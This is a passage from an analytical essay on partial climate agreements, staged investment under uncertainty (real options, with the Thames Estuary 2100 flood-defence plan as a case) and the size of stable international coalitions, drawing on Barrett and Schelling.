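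Stewart and colleagues claim that these kinds of regime are generally self-enforcing. That is plausible as long as p is large. If the project in the example saved only 6 in fuel, the country would lose 3 by taking part and would stay out. The approach therefore avoids free-riding by selecting cuts that countries were never strongly tempted to leave to others. Many of these cuts may still need an agreement, because nobody wants to bear the cost of organising a group or be the first to adopt an unfamiliar technology. The expensive cuts, which countries would make mainly for the sake of the climate, are as hard to obtain as before.

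### The Kigali Amendment

The best example of a successful block is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Manufacturers had replaced the ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. These gases do not damage the ozone layer, but many of them trap over a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2013 *Building Blocks for Global Climate Protection* recommended extending the Protocol to such substitutes. Governments did so in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, after the United States and the European Union pressed for it.

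The amendment sets a timetable for each group of countries. Most rich countries began to cut their use of HFCs in 2019 and must reduce it by about 85 per cent by 2036. China and most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. India and several other hot countries have until 2028 to freeze theirs. A UN scientific assessment published in 2022 estimated that full compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with no controls on HFCs.

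The Kigali negotiators had unusual advantages. Relatively few companies made the gases, and some of them had newer substitutes to sell. The Protocol already had a fund that paid for the transition in developing countries, officials who knew the industry, and powers to restrict trade with states outside it. The negotiators could use all of these, whereas a separate HFC treaty would have needed its own.

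Even so, a block can take decades to take full effect. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment, reports that emissions of fluorinated gases, the family that includes HFCs, grew faster in 2025 than fossil fuel emissions, although they are still a small part of the total. Many countries have only just begun their timetables, so this growth doesn't show that the amendment has failed, but a planner needs to account for the delay as well as the promised reduction.

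Kigali is also hard to repeat. Coal, oil and gas have far more producers and users than HFCs do, and governments have no equivalent treaty they could amend to limit these fuels.

### Measurement without reduction

Many climate initiatives offer their members much less than Kigali or a true club. Green (2015), in *The strength of weakness*, calls them "pseudo-clubs". Their membership is loose, their benefits are small and mostly open to outsiders, and they rarely punish rule-breaking. Her article develops the concept through two main cases, without a statistical sample. One is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a free set of standards for measuring an organisation's emissions. The other is CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects and publishes companies' reports.

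CDP and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol both spread widely because joining requires so little. More than 5,000 organisations reported to CDP when Green wrote, including 81 per cent of the world's 500 largest companies. The Protocol became the basis for almost every other standard for measuring a company's emissions. Governments then began to adopt it. At least eight countries required companies to report their emissions, and four of them appeared to have based their rules on the Protocol. Britain used it for companies listed on its stock exchange.

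Green explains this success with game theory's distinction between coordination and cooperation problems. Choosing a way to measure emissions is a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, because everyone benefits from using the same method and benefits more as others adopt it. Reducing emissions is a cooperation problem, because each participant is tempted to free-ride on the others' cuts. A voluntary standard can solve the coordination problem and make later regulation cheaper, because companies already know how to do the accounting. But it gives them no reason to emit less, and Green concludes that "governments will have to finish the job".

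Green's cases show that voluntary measurement can lead to public rules, but not how often it does, because she chose two of the most widely adopted schemes. She also warns that companies may set up weak schemes to head off stricter regulation, and cites 2003 research that found the worst polluters were the most likely to join programmes with weak rules. She expects the step from measurement to reduction to be more likely when companies believe regulation is coming, as some did before the Kyoto Protocol took effect.

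### Whether the parts add up

*A Building Blocks Strategy for Global Climate Change* (Stewart, Oppenheimer and Rudyk, 2015) predicted that voluntary national commitments would probably be too weak, and suggested that initiatives outside the UN process could grow to fill the gap. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement at the end of that year. The treaty has almost universal membership, but each government decides how much to promise, and the promises are not legally binding. The resulting combination of a common framework, national pledges and a growing number of sectoral initiatives resembles what Falkner and colleagues had recommended.

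The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual *Emissions Gap Report* compares expected emissions with those needed to meet the Paris temperature goals. The figures below come from the executive summary of the October 2026 edition, as reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

| Path for world emissions | Cut from 2025 level by 2030 | Cut from 2025 level by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
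| Lowest remaining path that exceeds 1.5°C and then returns to it | 18% | 45% |
| Path that keeps warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| New national pledges, if governments carry them all out | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Even if countries also carry out the pledges that depend on outside support, emissions in 2035 will be 16 billion tonnes above the first path and 6 billion above the second. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their annual emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

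The gap would have been larger, at 25 billion tonnes, if UNEP had kept the path to 1.5°C from its 2025 edition. That path assumed cuts from 2020 onwards, which never happened, so the 2026 edition uses one on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century. The new path gives only about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, and that chance depends on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. According to UNEP, it is no longer possible to keep warming at or very close to 1.5°C throughout.

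It is hard to establish how much of the progress so far is due to sectoral initiatives, because researchers would have to know what members would have done anyway. This is especially difficult when members benefit overall from a club's measures, since they might have taken them without the club. Trends in each sector give a rough indication. According to *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), from IIASA, a research institute that contributed to the UNEP report, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected when governments signed the Paris Agreement. It is the only area of climate action on track to meet governments' 2030 goals.

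The growth of renewables fits the theory that countries act for reasons other than climate, but much of that growth came from separate national decisions. Germany and China did not need an agreement with each other to expand solar power. Germany created a large market for it with a law passed in 2000, and China increased its production of solar panels more than a hundredfold in about a decade from 2005.

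Methane is a less successful case. In 2021 more than 100 countries launched the Global Methane Pledge, which aims to cut global methane emissions by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from the research group Climate Action Tracker, reports that emissions rose by 3.5 per cent from 2020 to 2023. The pledge was new for much of that period, so these figures are an early test. But China, India and Russia did not join at its launch, and it gives no member a specific share of the reduction, so a government can sign, do little and say that the group as a whole is responsible for the result.

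The blocks also overlap. A city that replaces its diesel buses may report the saving to a network of cities, while the national government counts it towards its Paris pledge. Both reports can be accurate, but adding them together overstates the total. Other emissions fall outside all the blocks. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* cites estimates that armed forces produce about 5.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, and notes that governments do not have to report them under Kyoto or Paris.

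Nobody is responsible for making up the shortfall. UNEP can calculate it, and the Paris Agreement requires governments to review their collective progress and submit new pledges every five years. But no institution can order a particular country to cut another half a billion tonnes.

### The proponents' reply

Defenders of building blocks can reply that partial agreements should instead be judged against having no treaty, if the realistic alternative was continued deadlock. Falkner and colleagues called their strategy second-best from the start because they thought the major emitters would not accept a comprehensive binding treaty.

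Some evidence supports this view. Health Policy Watch reports that the warming expected under current policies has fallen by about 1°C since 2015, a large improvement for a regime that cannot compel anyone. Cheaper solar and wind power would have caused some of that drop even without diplomacy, and we can't know how much would have happened without the Paris Agreement. But the evidence doesn't suggest that a better treaty was available, and the countries that blocked one in 2009 had much the same objections afterwards.

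The reply is a weaker defence of the larger promise that partial agreements would lead to a sufficient global one. Stewart and colleagues expected partial regimes to build trust and "help secure eventual agreement on a global climate treaty". But Climate Action Tracker finds that collective action has stalled for five years, as retreats in some countries have cancelled advances in others. It expects warming of 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies, slightly more than it projected between 2021 and 2024. IIASA reports UNEP's estimates as 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments also deliver their pledges, and notes that the latest round of pledges has made a negligible difference.

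### Goals that divide well and goals that leave a remainder

Climate change is well suited to partial agreements because most of the benefit can be achieved in parts. Warming of 2.6°C would do less harm than warming of 2.8°C, even though both miss the target. Similarly, if a member leaves, only part of the benefit is lost. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American pledges, after the United States left the Paris Agreement, adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming. That increase is serious, but the remaining members' efforts still reduce warming.

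A goal with these properties divides well, particularly if each part has an identifiable group of producers and an affordable substitute, as HFCs did. Common standards also suit this approach, since people have their own reasons to adopt them once others have. The planner can begin with whichever block is ready without waiting for the rest.

Other parts of the climate problem are harder to divide. Global temperature keeps rising until net carbon dioxide emissions reach about zero, so agreements that clean up electricity and cars but leave out steel, cement and aviation will slow the warming without stopping it. The bargain between the United States and China was also hard to divide, because each made its own restraint depend on the other's, and no agreement about forests could have substituted for restraint by the other country. Voluntary initiatives can't provide the authority to decide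 who must make up a shortfall in cuts either, since their members join on the understanding that nobody will impose additional cuts on them.

This remainder can be the whole goal when the benefit depends on everyone's restraint. Suppose ten countries share a fishery, and any one of their fleets could destroy the stock by catching young fish. Agreements on port inspections, research and compensation might each succeed, and some would make a ban on catching young fish easier to enforce. But the stock will still collapse if one country refuses the ban. The planner can divide the preparations into blocks, but still needs all ten countries to accept the ban.

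## Committing money and effort in stages: what real options add and when they fail

A funder can often pay for a goal in stages, even if completing only part of it would be useless. The two villages in the earlier example paid for their flood wall in instalments so that neither could gain by defaulting. Here a single funder uses stages to find out whether a goal is worth its full cost. Staging is especially attractive for large projects, which often cost more than forecast. But it takes time, and each stage gives other people a chance to intervene.

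### The value of being able to stop

An option on a share is a contract that lets its holder buy the share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose the fixed price is 50. If the share rises to 70, the holder buys it for 50 and gains 20. If it falls to 30, the holder does nothing and loses only what the option cost. In the earlier mining example, the cost of the test drilling is the price of the option, and the cost of digging the mine is the fixed price.

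Suppose a threshold goal costs 100, with a first stage of 20 and a second of 80. It will be worth 200 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. A funder who commits to everything at once can expect

0.4 × 200 − 100 = −20

and should refuse. But if the first stage reveals whether the goal will succeed, the funder can pay 20, continue only if the news is good, and then gain 200 − 80 = 120:

−20 + 0.4 × 120 = +28

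The improvement of 48 is the funder's expected saving, since in 60 per cent of cases it avoids spending 80 on a failure.

If the funder learns nothing from the first stage, the improvement disappears. After paying 20, the funder still sees a 0.4 chance of success, so continuing is worth 0.4 × 200 − 80 = 0. The whole plan is then worth −20, the same as committing everything at the start. If the first stage correctly predicts success or failure four times in five, the plan is worth 8.8. The prediction has to be right about 71 per cent of the time to justify the first stage's price of 20.

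### Learning by doing the work

In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981), the economists Roberts and Weitzman worked out when a single funder should continue a project with many stages. The funder pays as the work proceeds, gets nothing until the end and can abandon the project at any time. The project is therefore a threshold goal that depends on effort.

The funder starts with an estimate of the final benefit, which follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Good or bad results move μ up or down, and σ shrinks as the work teaches the funder more. In the main version of the model, σ shrinks in proportion to C, the expected cost of finishing, so a project with half its cost remaining also has half its uncertainty remaining. Roberts and Weitzman proved that the funder should continue if

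C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average value of Y in the cases where Y is at least μ. The formula isn't intuitive, but its consequences are easier to see in numbers. For a project with 100 in expected costs still to pay, it gives these cutoffs:

| Uncertainty about the final benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
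|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

Without uncertainty, this is the ordinary test that benefits must exceed costs. As uncertainty grows, the funder should accept worse prospects. A negative expected benefit means the finished project would probably be worse than what already exists, as when a new technology is inferior to the old one. The funder wouldn't complete such a project, but a few more stages might show that the estimate was too low.

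These lenient cutoffs depend on learning early enough. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of a new aircraft, for which wind-tunnel tests on small models remove much of the uncertainty at little cost, so the funder can be very lenient at first. But if most of the uncertainty remains until late in the work, a project with a long way to go has to pass almost the ordinary test, because the right to stop adds little value. Many threshold goals are probably like this. If a treaty works only with nearly full membership, its members may learn little about its effects until almost every country has joined.

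Uncertainty about costs makes no difference in this model, because the funder can't learn anything about later costs from early ones. In practice, an expensive first stage is often a sign that later stages will be expensive too. Pindyck later studied projects whose cost is uncertain, using the decision to start or continue a nuclear power plant in the 1980s as his example. In his analysis, uncertainty about the difficulty of the work is a reason to begin, because builders discover how hard it is only by building, but they can watch the price of labour and materials without starting, so uncertainty about prices is a reason to wait.

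### Waiting for news from outside

*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994), the standard textbook on real options, is mostly about news that arrives whether or not anyone starts work. It assumes that the investor can't fully recover money once it is spent, doesn't know what the investment will earn, and can choose when to invest. Under these conditions, investing today gives up the option to wait, and the investor should count the value of that option as a cost.

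One of their examples is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $600 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. A conventional calculation would justify building now because the expected value is positive, but waiting is better. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under fairly ordinary conditions it can be best to wait until benefits are twice the cost.

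Bridges and flood barriers also take years to build. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck 1985; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, 1987) added construction time to the analysis. Its example is a factory that costs $6 million and earns nothing until it is finished. The firm can spend at most $1 million a year on construction. The value of a finished factory fluctuates by about 20 per cent a year, and each year of delay costs the firm earnings worth 6 per cent of that value. The firm can pause and resume at no cost but can't recover what it has spent. Each payment buys the right to make the next one, and the firm learns nothing from building about what the factory will be worth.

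Majd and Pindyck calculate that the firm should start only if a finished factory would be worth at least $11.02 million today. That is about double the present value of the construction payments, $5.65 million. Part of the gap covers earnings the firm loses during six years of building, and a conventional calculation that allowed for these would set the cutoff at about $8.1 million. The remaining $2.9 million or so is the value of being able to wait. If the factory's value fluctuated by 40 per cent a year, the cutoff would rise to $24.53 million.

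The cutoff falls as the work proceeds, because the firm compares the finished factory's value only with the remaining cost. The cutoff is $5.21 million with $3 million left to spend, and $1.82 million with $1 million left. A factory worth $6 million is therefore not worth starting, but is worth finishing once it is half built. This gives a threshold project some protection near the end and almost none at the beginning.

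Roberts and Weitzman's model implies starting sooner than the ordinary test does, and Majd and Pindyck's implies starting later, because the two differ in where the information comes from. A planner can ask what the funder would learn over the next two years if nobody did any work. If the funder would learn nothing new, a cheap first stage is worth starting now. If the important facts would emerge anyway, waiting may be better, provided that the goal will still be reachable afterwards.

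### When the window can close

For many threshold goals, that is far from certain. Let q be the probability that the window closes between the first stage and the second, and suppose the funder finds out before paying the 80. In the original example, staging is then worth

−20 + 48(1 − q)

This falls to zero when q is about 0.58. If the window is more likely than that to close, the funder should do nothing, since full commitment still loses 20.

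The choice is harder when the goal is more likely to succeed. With a success probability of 0.7, full commitment is worth 0.7 × 200 − 100 = 40, while staging is worth

−20 + 84(1 − q)

With no risk of delay, staging wins by 64 to 40. But once q exceeds about 0.29, full commitment is better. In general, if success has probability p, the finished goal is worth B and the last stage costs L, staging beats full commitment when

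q < (1 − p)L / (p(B − L))

The numerator is the money the funder expects to save on failures, and the denominator is what the funder would lose by missing the window on a success. Staging is therefore most useful for doubtful goals with an expensive last stage, and least useful for promising goals that would be worth far more than they cost.

This comparison assumes that full commitment finishes in time. If full commitment has a 10 per cent chance of missing the window, its value drops from 40 to 26, and staging remains better until q reaches about 0.45. A planner should estimate the risk that each plan finishes late.

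### Designing the stages

Partial agreements can begin with whichever subject is ready, but the order of the stages matters more in a single threshold project. Roberts and Weitzman showed that a funder who can choose the order should begin with the stages that yield the most information per unit of cost. Suppose a project depends on two uncertain components, each with an even chance of failing. Testing one costs 10 and testing the other costs 40. Starting with the cheaper test costs 30 on average, because half the time the expensive test is unnecessary. Starting with the expensive test costs 45. Agencies planning a bridge should therefore check whether the rock will hold the anchors before they build the approach roads, although they may prefer to start with the roads because that work is easy and shows visible progress.

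The funder should write the test for continuing before the first stage begins. In the example, the 20 has already been spent when the funder decides, so continuing is worthwhile if the probability of success times 200 is more than 80, which means a probability of more than 40 per cent. For a real project, the planner has to translate this threshold into something people can observe, such as "the sensors detect nine out of ten hidden sites in a blind trial". It is safer if the people who chose the project don't apply the test, because they may judge it poorly. Barry Staw found in 1976 that business students gave more money to a failing company division when they had made the original decision to invest in it.

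The test should also have a deadline. Otherwise a funder who finds it awkward either to stop or to continue can keep commissioning more studies, and the project stalls without anyone having decided to end it. One extension might be reasonable if the result of a trial is ambiguous.

A right to continue is worth little without the money to use it. In the example with a 0.4 chance of success, the first stage is worth funding only if there is at least a 42 per cent chance that money will be available for the second. The funder can put that money in a separate account, or a legislature can approve it in advance, to be released if the project passes its test. Other programmes can't use the money while it is reserved. But if nobody is willing to reserve it even conditionally, that is a sign that the last stage may never happen.

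The budget should count delay as a cost. If the window has a 10 per cent chance of closing each year, the chance that it has closed, q, is 27 per cent after three years and 34 per cent after four. In the example with a 0.7 chance of success, a trial is therefore worthwhile if it takes three years but not if it takes four. Each ten percentage points of q costs the funder 8.4, so it would be worth spending up to that much to cut q by ten points, perhaps by preparing designs and permits for the second stage during the first. Majd and Pindyck similarly calculated that, when a finished factory was worth $10 million, being able to build it in six years instead of twelve added nearly $1 million to the project's value.

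### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defences are a large-scale public example of staging. The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, in east London, which the Environment Agency closes against storm tides. Replacing it would be a threshold project, because a partly built barrier holds back no water. In 2012 the Agency and its partners published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan to adapt the defences to rising seas over the rest of the century without immediately choosing the next barrier. According to the Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and 586,000 homes.

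The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven long-term options. Four have similar balances of costs and benefits: upgrading the existing barrier, upgrading it and adding areas to store flood water, and building a new one at either of two sites downstream. The other three have a second set of gates, and locks for ships. Expected sea levels don't yet justify the cost of these three, but the Agency thinks London will need a barrier of that kind by 2120 whichever option it chooses now.

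| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 2030 | Reassess all the options |
| 2040 | Choose one; finish the first raising of walls downstream of the barrier |
| 2050 | Finish the first raising of walls upstream |
| 2070 | Have the chosen option working; finish the second raising downstream |
| 2090 | Finish the second raising upstream |
| 2120 | Have a barrier with locks and a second set of gates working |

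Unlike the first nine segments of a bridge, the walls are useful before the rest is complete. They can also extend the life of the existing barrier, because higher walls upstream let the Environment Agency allow higher tides through without closing the gates, and fewer closures leave more time for maintenance. The Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* describes two other ways to reduce closures: more accurate tide forecasts by 2030 and, from 2035, no longer using the barrier against smaller river floods. In the example's terms, these measures reduce q.

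To keep its options open until it chooses, the Agency needs rights to land for all of them, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. It has marked areas of four and seven square kilometres around the two possible sites for a new barrier, intends to narrow these down, and wants a land plan by 2030. It has been less definite about money. The plan set 2025 as the date for an investment strategy that would explore how to pay for the barrier.

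The Environment Agency checks indicators such as sea level and the condition of the walls every five years, and it updates the plan at least every ten. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports the results of the first full review. The Agency brought forward the deadline for raising walls upstream from 2065 to 2050. It also brought forward the choice of a barrier from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The Agency had favoured two options in 2012, but it kept all the options because the review found that their costs and benefits had become closer.

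The Agency moved the deadline for the walls forward because it was concerned about how often it would have to close the barrier's gates. A plan that tracked only sea level would have missed this problem. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reported that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, and that the 2070 date for the barrier did not need to change. Brand and Haigh describe a forecasting tool that simulated many possible futures, combining sea level with storm surges, tidal cycles and improvements in forecasting. Its results helped to persuade the planners to bring the deadline for the walls forward by 15 years.

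The date for the barrier itself is now in doubt. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), the plan's main page, has included a summary of a 15-year monitoring review since 6 August 2026. Later that month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior Agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because it was closing more often than expected. A new one could cost at least £20 billion and take up to 30 years to build. The Agency replied that it was assessing options, including an upgrade or replacement.

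The latest safe date for a decision is the date the barrier is needed minus the time it takes to deliver. If delivery takes 30 years, a decision in 2040 produces a barrier in 2070, with no time to spare. If London needs the barrier between 2050 and 2060, the decision was due between 2020 and 2030. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the plan's "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that the existing barrier took 31 years to deliver after the 1953 flood. Another expert in the same article was fairly confident that the existing barrier could last until 2050 or 2060 if the Agency reduced closures and raised the walls.

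Most of those 31 years passed before construction. Officials chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974, and the barrier opened ten years later. If the next barrier follows the same pattern, the Agency could save the most time by completing designs, land purchases and approvals early, for much less than £20 billion, and it could still change its plans before construction. Under the current plan, the Agency has been good at learning and revising dates, but the plan has left little margin for error in its estimates.

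### Rivals and the cost of waiting

The Agency's plans don't affect the sea, but in many other projects somebody else's actions can end the chance to invest. Suppose a competitor might take over the widget market while Dixit and Pindyck's investor waits for next year's price. Waiting is worth $773 if the market is still open and nothing if it isn't. Building now is worth $600, so it is better than waiting once the chance of losing the market exceeds 22 per cent. Majd and Pindyck acknowledge that their rule is incomplete when competitors can enter, because the project's value and the cost of delay then depend on the competitors' decisions.

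Steven Grenadier showed in 2002 that competition among many firms can remove almost all the value of waiting, so firms invest about as soon as benefits exceed costs. In *Strategic Growth Options* (1998), Nalin Kulatilaka and Enrico Perotti considered an early investment that gives a firm an advantage over its rivals, for instance by discouraging them from entering the market. If the advantage is large enough, greater uncertainty becomes a reason to invest sooner.

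Rivalry can also slow things down. Helen Weeds found in 2002 that two firms competing for a patent may both wait longer than a single firm would, because each knows that starting work would provoke a race. Contributors to a shared goal can also delay because each hopes another will pay for the information. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter saw signs of this among American oil companies with neighbouring offshore leases, where one company's test well informed the others. Exploratory drilling slowed after the first year of the leases and rose again shortly before they expired. If several governments would benefit from the same trial, they can avoid this delay by sharing its cost from the start.

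When a policy is meant to restrain an activity, the rivals are often the parties carrying it out. While governments study a fishery, fleets may buy more boats, which gives their owners more reason to oppose a limit. Developers of frontier AI can make a planned limit obsolete while governments are still testing how to verify it. In such cases q depends partly on how fast these parties can move, and they may speed up if they see a limit coming. An interim measure, such as a temporary freeze on new boats, can keep the final limit possible during the trial, although it needs some of the same agreement that the final limit would.

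### Stopping points and opponents

In the models, only the funder can stop a project. In politics, a review that lets the government end a project also gives opponents a chance to end it. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, depended on annual funding votes in the US Congress. The House of Representatives voted against it in 1992, but the Senate rescued it. Opponents won in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug roughly a quarter of the tunnel. The estimated cost had more than doubled by then, so cancelling the project may have been sensible, but physicists could not run any experiments with what had been built.

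If opponents have a 10 per cent chance of stopping a good project at each review, it has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five reviews. In the two-stage example, q must include both this risk and the risk of running out of time. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that the window closes and a 20 per cent chance that opponents win the vote on the second stage. With a 0.7 chance of success, staging would still be better than full commitment if only one of these risks applied. Together they raise q to 32 per cent, which makes full commitment better.

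Suppliers and partners also respond to the funder's right to stop. A company may refuse to train specialists for a second stage that might never come, or charge more for doing so. A country may hold back its own contribution until it sees whether the leading government continues. Once the funder has paid for the first stage, anyone who controls something essential to the second can demand a high price for it. In the example, the funder still stands to gain 120 after a successful first stage, so the owner of the last plot of land could ask for nearly all of that. Buying an option on the land before the first stage begins costs less.

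Defenders of staging can reply that full commitment may be no safer. A legislature can vote for the entire cost today and repeal the decision next year, and supporters may never get a majority for it at all. When success is only 40 per cent likely, the funder would be right to refuse full commitment. A small first stage may be the only start that is politically possible, and it makes the rest easier to justify because less of the cost remains. Because opponents understand this, they may fight a small trial as hard as the full project.

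The planner can reduce the danger by changing what happens if nobody acts. When a project ends unless the legislature votes to continue it, opponents can stop a good project by delaying the vote. This is harder if the project has reserved money and continues unless an independent panel finds that it has failed the published test. The panel can still stop a bad project, but that gives it considerable power, so both sides need to accept its members before the results come in.

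The number of reviews also matters. Each should come just after a stage that could change a reasonable funder's mind, such as a blind trial or the first firm bids from builders. If an annual review has no new evidence to consider, the funder learns nothing and opponents get another chance to stop the project.

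## Choosing the founders and the number that starts the obligations

When a goal depends on participation, the planner has to decide who should begin and how many must join before the obligations start. Before giving anything up, each government wants to know that enough others will act, but it may also hope that they will act without it. The choice of founders and the starting number affect both how assured a government feels and how tempted it is to stay out.

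### The smallest gainful coalition

The American economist Thomas Schelling studied either-or choices in which each person's result depends on how many others make the same choice. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the other players wore none. One player said, however, that nobody would mind a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

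For problems in which everyone is tempted to free-ride, Schelling used k for the size of the smallest gainful coalition, meaning the fewest members who can cooperate and be better off than with no coalition, even if everyone else stays out. These members may resent the free-riders, who do better still.

Suppose each of ten equal states would lose 5 by restraining itself, but would give all ten states, including itself, a benefit of 2. A state acting alone has a net loss of 3. If two states act, each receives 4 and has a net loss of 1. If three act, each receives 6 and has a net gain of 1, so k is 3. The seven outsiders also receive 6 each and lose nothing.

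The value of k can depend on how many outsiders there are. Shipowners who pay for a lighthouse need only enough members to spread the cost, however many other ships use the light. But an agreement to limit an activity may need more members when there are more outsiders, because outsiders can undo the restraint. Schelling imagined a harbour that clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once. Among 100 owners, 90 could agree to sail a third of the time, which would put 30 of their ships out at any moment and leave room for the ten outsiders. With 120 owners, all of them would have to join, so twenty newcomers would raise the required membership by thirty. A planner who wants to limit a profitable activity should therefore count the states or companies that could take it up later, as well as those already doing it.

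### Why stable clubs tend to be small

A club that benefits its members may still lose them if each would do better outside. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in treaties that no court or world government can enforce. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share the resource, such treaties can achieve little more than no agreement would. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reached a related result with simpler mathematics, which fits the ten-state example.

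Let c be the cost of restraint and d the benefit that each restrainer gives every state. With z members, each member's payoff is

dz − c

and each outsider's payoff is dz. Members gain when z is greater than c/d, so k is the smallest whole number above c/d. In the example c/d is 2.5, which again gives 3.

Barrett assumes that members decide together and do whatever serves them best as a group. If one of three members leaves, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they stop. The state that left then gets 0 instead of the 1 it had as a member, so it has a reason to stay. But if one of four members leaves, the other three still gain by continuing, and the state that left gets 6 instead of 3. A club of four therefore shrinks to three, and a fourth state has no reason to join.

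If all ten states restrained themselves, each would gain 15, for a total of 150. The stable club of three produces a total gain of 45, most of which goes to outsiders. If each state's restraint gave every state 4 instead of 2, the possible total would rise to 350, but the stable club would shrink to two, because two members would be enough to gain, and the total would be only 70. If the benefit were only 0.6, the club would need nine members and would produce 9 of a possible 10. Stable clubs therefore capture the smallest share of the possible gains when those gains are largest. In an extreme case of Barrett's, each state that restrains itself loses 149 and gives every state, including itself, 1. A treaty can hold 150 states together in that case, but each has a net gain of only 1.

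The gains from cooperation can be small even when the benefits of action are large. Barrett argues that the benefits of protecting the ozone layer were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the most harmful chemicals even if no other country did. A treaty added relatively little to what they would have done anyway. Its harder tasks were to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and to keep production from moving to non-members.

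The model treats all states as identical and ignores politics within them, and both assumptions matter. Harstad and Kessler model governments that want future policies to be sustainable but are tempted to consume more while in office. A treaty lets them bind their successors, so more countries sign than in the standard theory, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. A state may also join for benefits that outsiders don't receive, such as the cheaper energy in the earlier proposals for climate clubs.

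Schelling's article suggests another option, forming several small clubs. Suppose three states in the original example have committed themselves, so the seven outsiders receive 6 each. If three of the seven form a second club, its members get 12 − 5 = 7 instead. A third club of three is worthwhile for the same reason, which leaves nine states restraining themselves and one outside, for a total gain of 135. A single club of eight would leave two outsiders with 16 each, and they would get only 15 each if both joined. Schelling concluded that a coalition can be "too large", because it can leave the remaining states without a reason to organise. Three separate clubs are still hard to arrange, since every state would prefer to be the one that stays out.

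### A goal that pays only at seven

Now suppose a state still loses 5 by restraining itself, but every state gets a benefit of 10 once seven states do so, and no benefit before that. The table compares this goal with the first one, where the benefit rose steadily.

| States restraining themselves | Steady benefit: each member gets | Steady benefit: each outsider gets | Threshold at seven: each member gets | Threshold at seven: each outsider gets |
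|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | −5 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 12 | −5 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 11 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 5 | – |

A founding club of three or six loses 5 per member for as long as it remains alone. The smallest coalition that gains has risen to seven. Forming separate small clubs doesn't help either, unless they have at least seven members in total.

Once seven states have joined, the threshold keeps them together, because a member that leaves saves 5 but loses 10. With the steady benefit, members stayed in a club of three because the others would stop if one of them left. Here the benefit disappears even if the other six carry on, so cooperation doesn't depend on members believing that the others would stop. An eighth member, however, would contribute 5 without adding any benefit, and so would gain by leaving. Seven members also reach the goal with the smallest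 total contribution, for a total gain of 65, compared with 50 when all ten take part.

In practice a club of exactly seven can easily fail. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of failing to keep its promise, there is only a 48 per cent chance that all seven will keep their promises. An eighth member raises the chance that at least seven comply to 81 per cent, and a ninth raises it to 95 per cent. Adding the eighth is worth about 3.3 to each of the ten states, or 33 in total. The eighth state would spend 5 and gain only about 3.3, so the others may have to offer it something to join.

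The ten states must also settle which three stay outside. Each would rather be outside a group of seven than in it, and the outcome can depend on who commits first. Barrett analyses this using Milinski's game at a 90 per cent risk of loss, where six players with €40 each need to raise €120. Suppose all six agree to give €20 and one then withdraws. The other five can commit to giving a total of €84 and no more, which leaves €36 for the sixth to pay. Barrett assumes that the sixth pays, though it can expect to end with €4 whether it pays or refuses, €16 less than if it had kept to the agreement.

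If the player who withdraws can commit first, the result is the opposite. Once it has firmly refused to give anything, the other five do better to pay €24 each and keep €16 than to let the effort fail and expect to keep €4. The refuser keeps all €40. *Not it* (McEvoy, 2009) tested whether players hurry to opt out of coalitions that don't need everyone, leaving the cost to those who haven't yet decided. In theory they should, and participants did so more often when free-riding paid better. Negotiators can therefore lose time when states compete to announce that they won't join.

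### Making the obligations conditional

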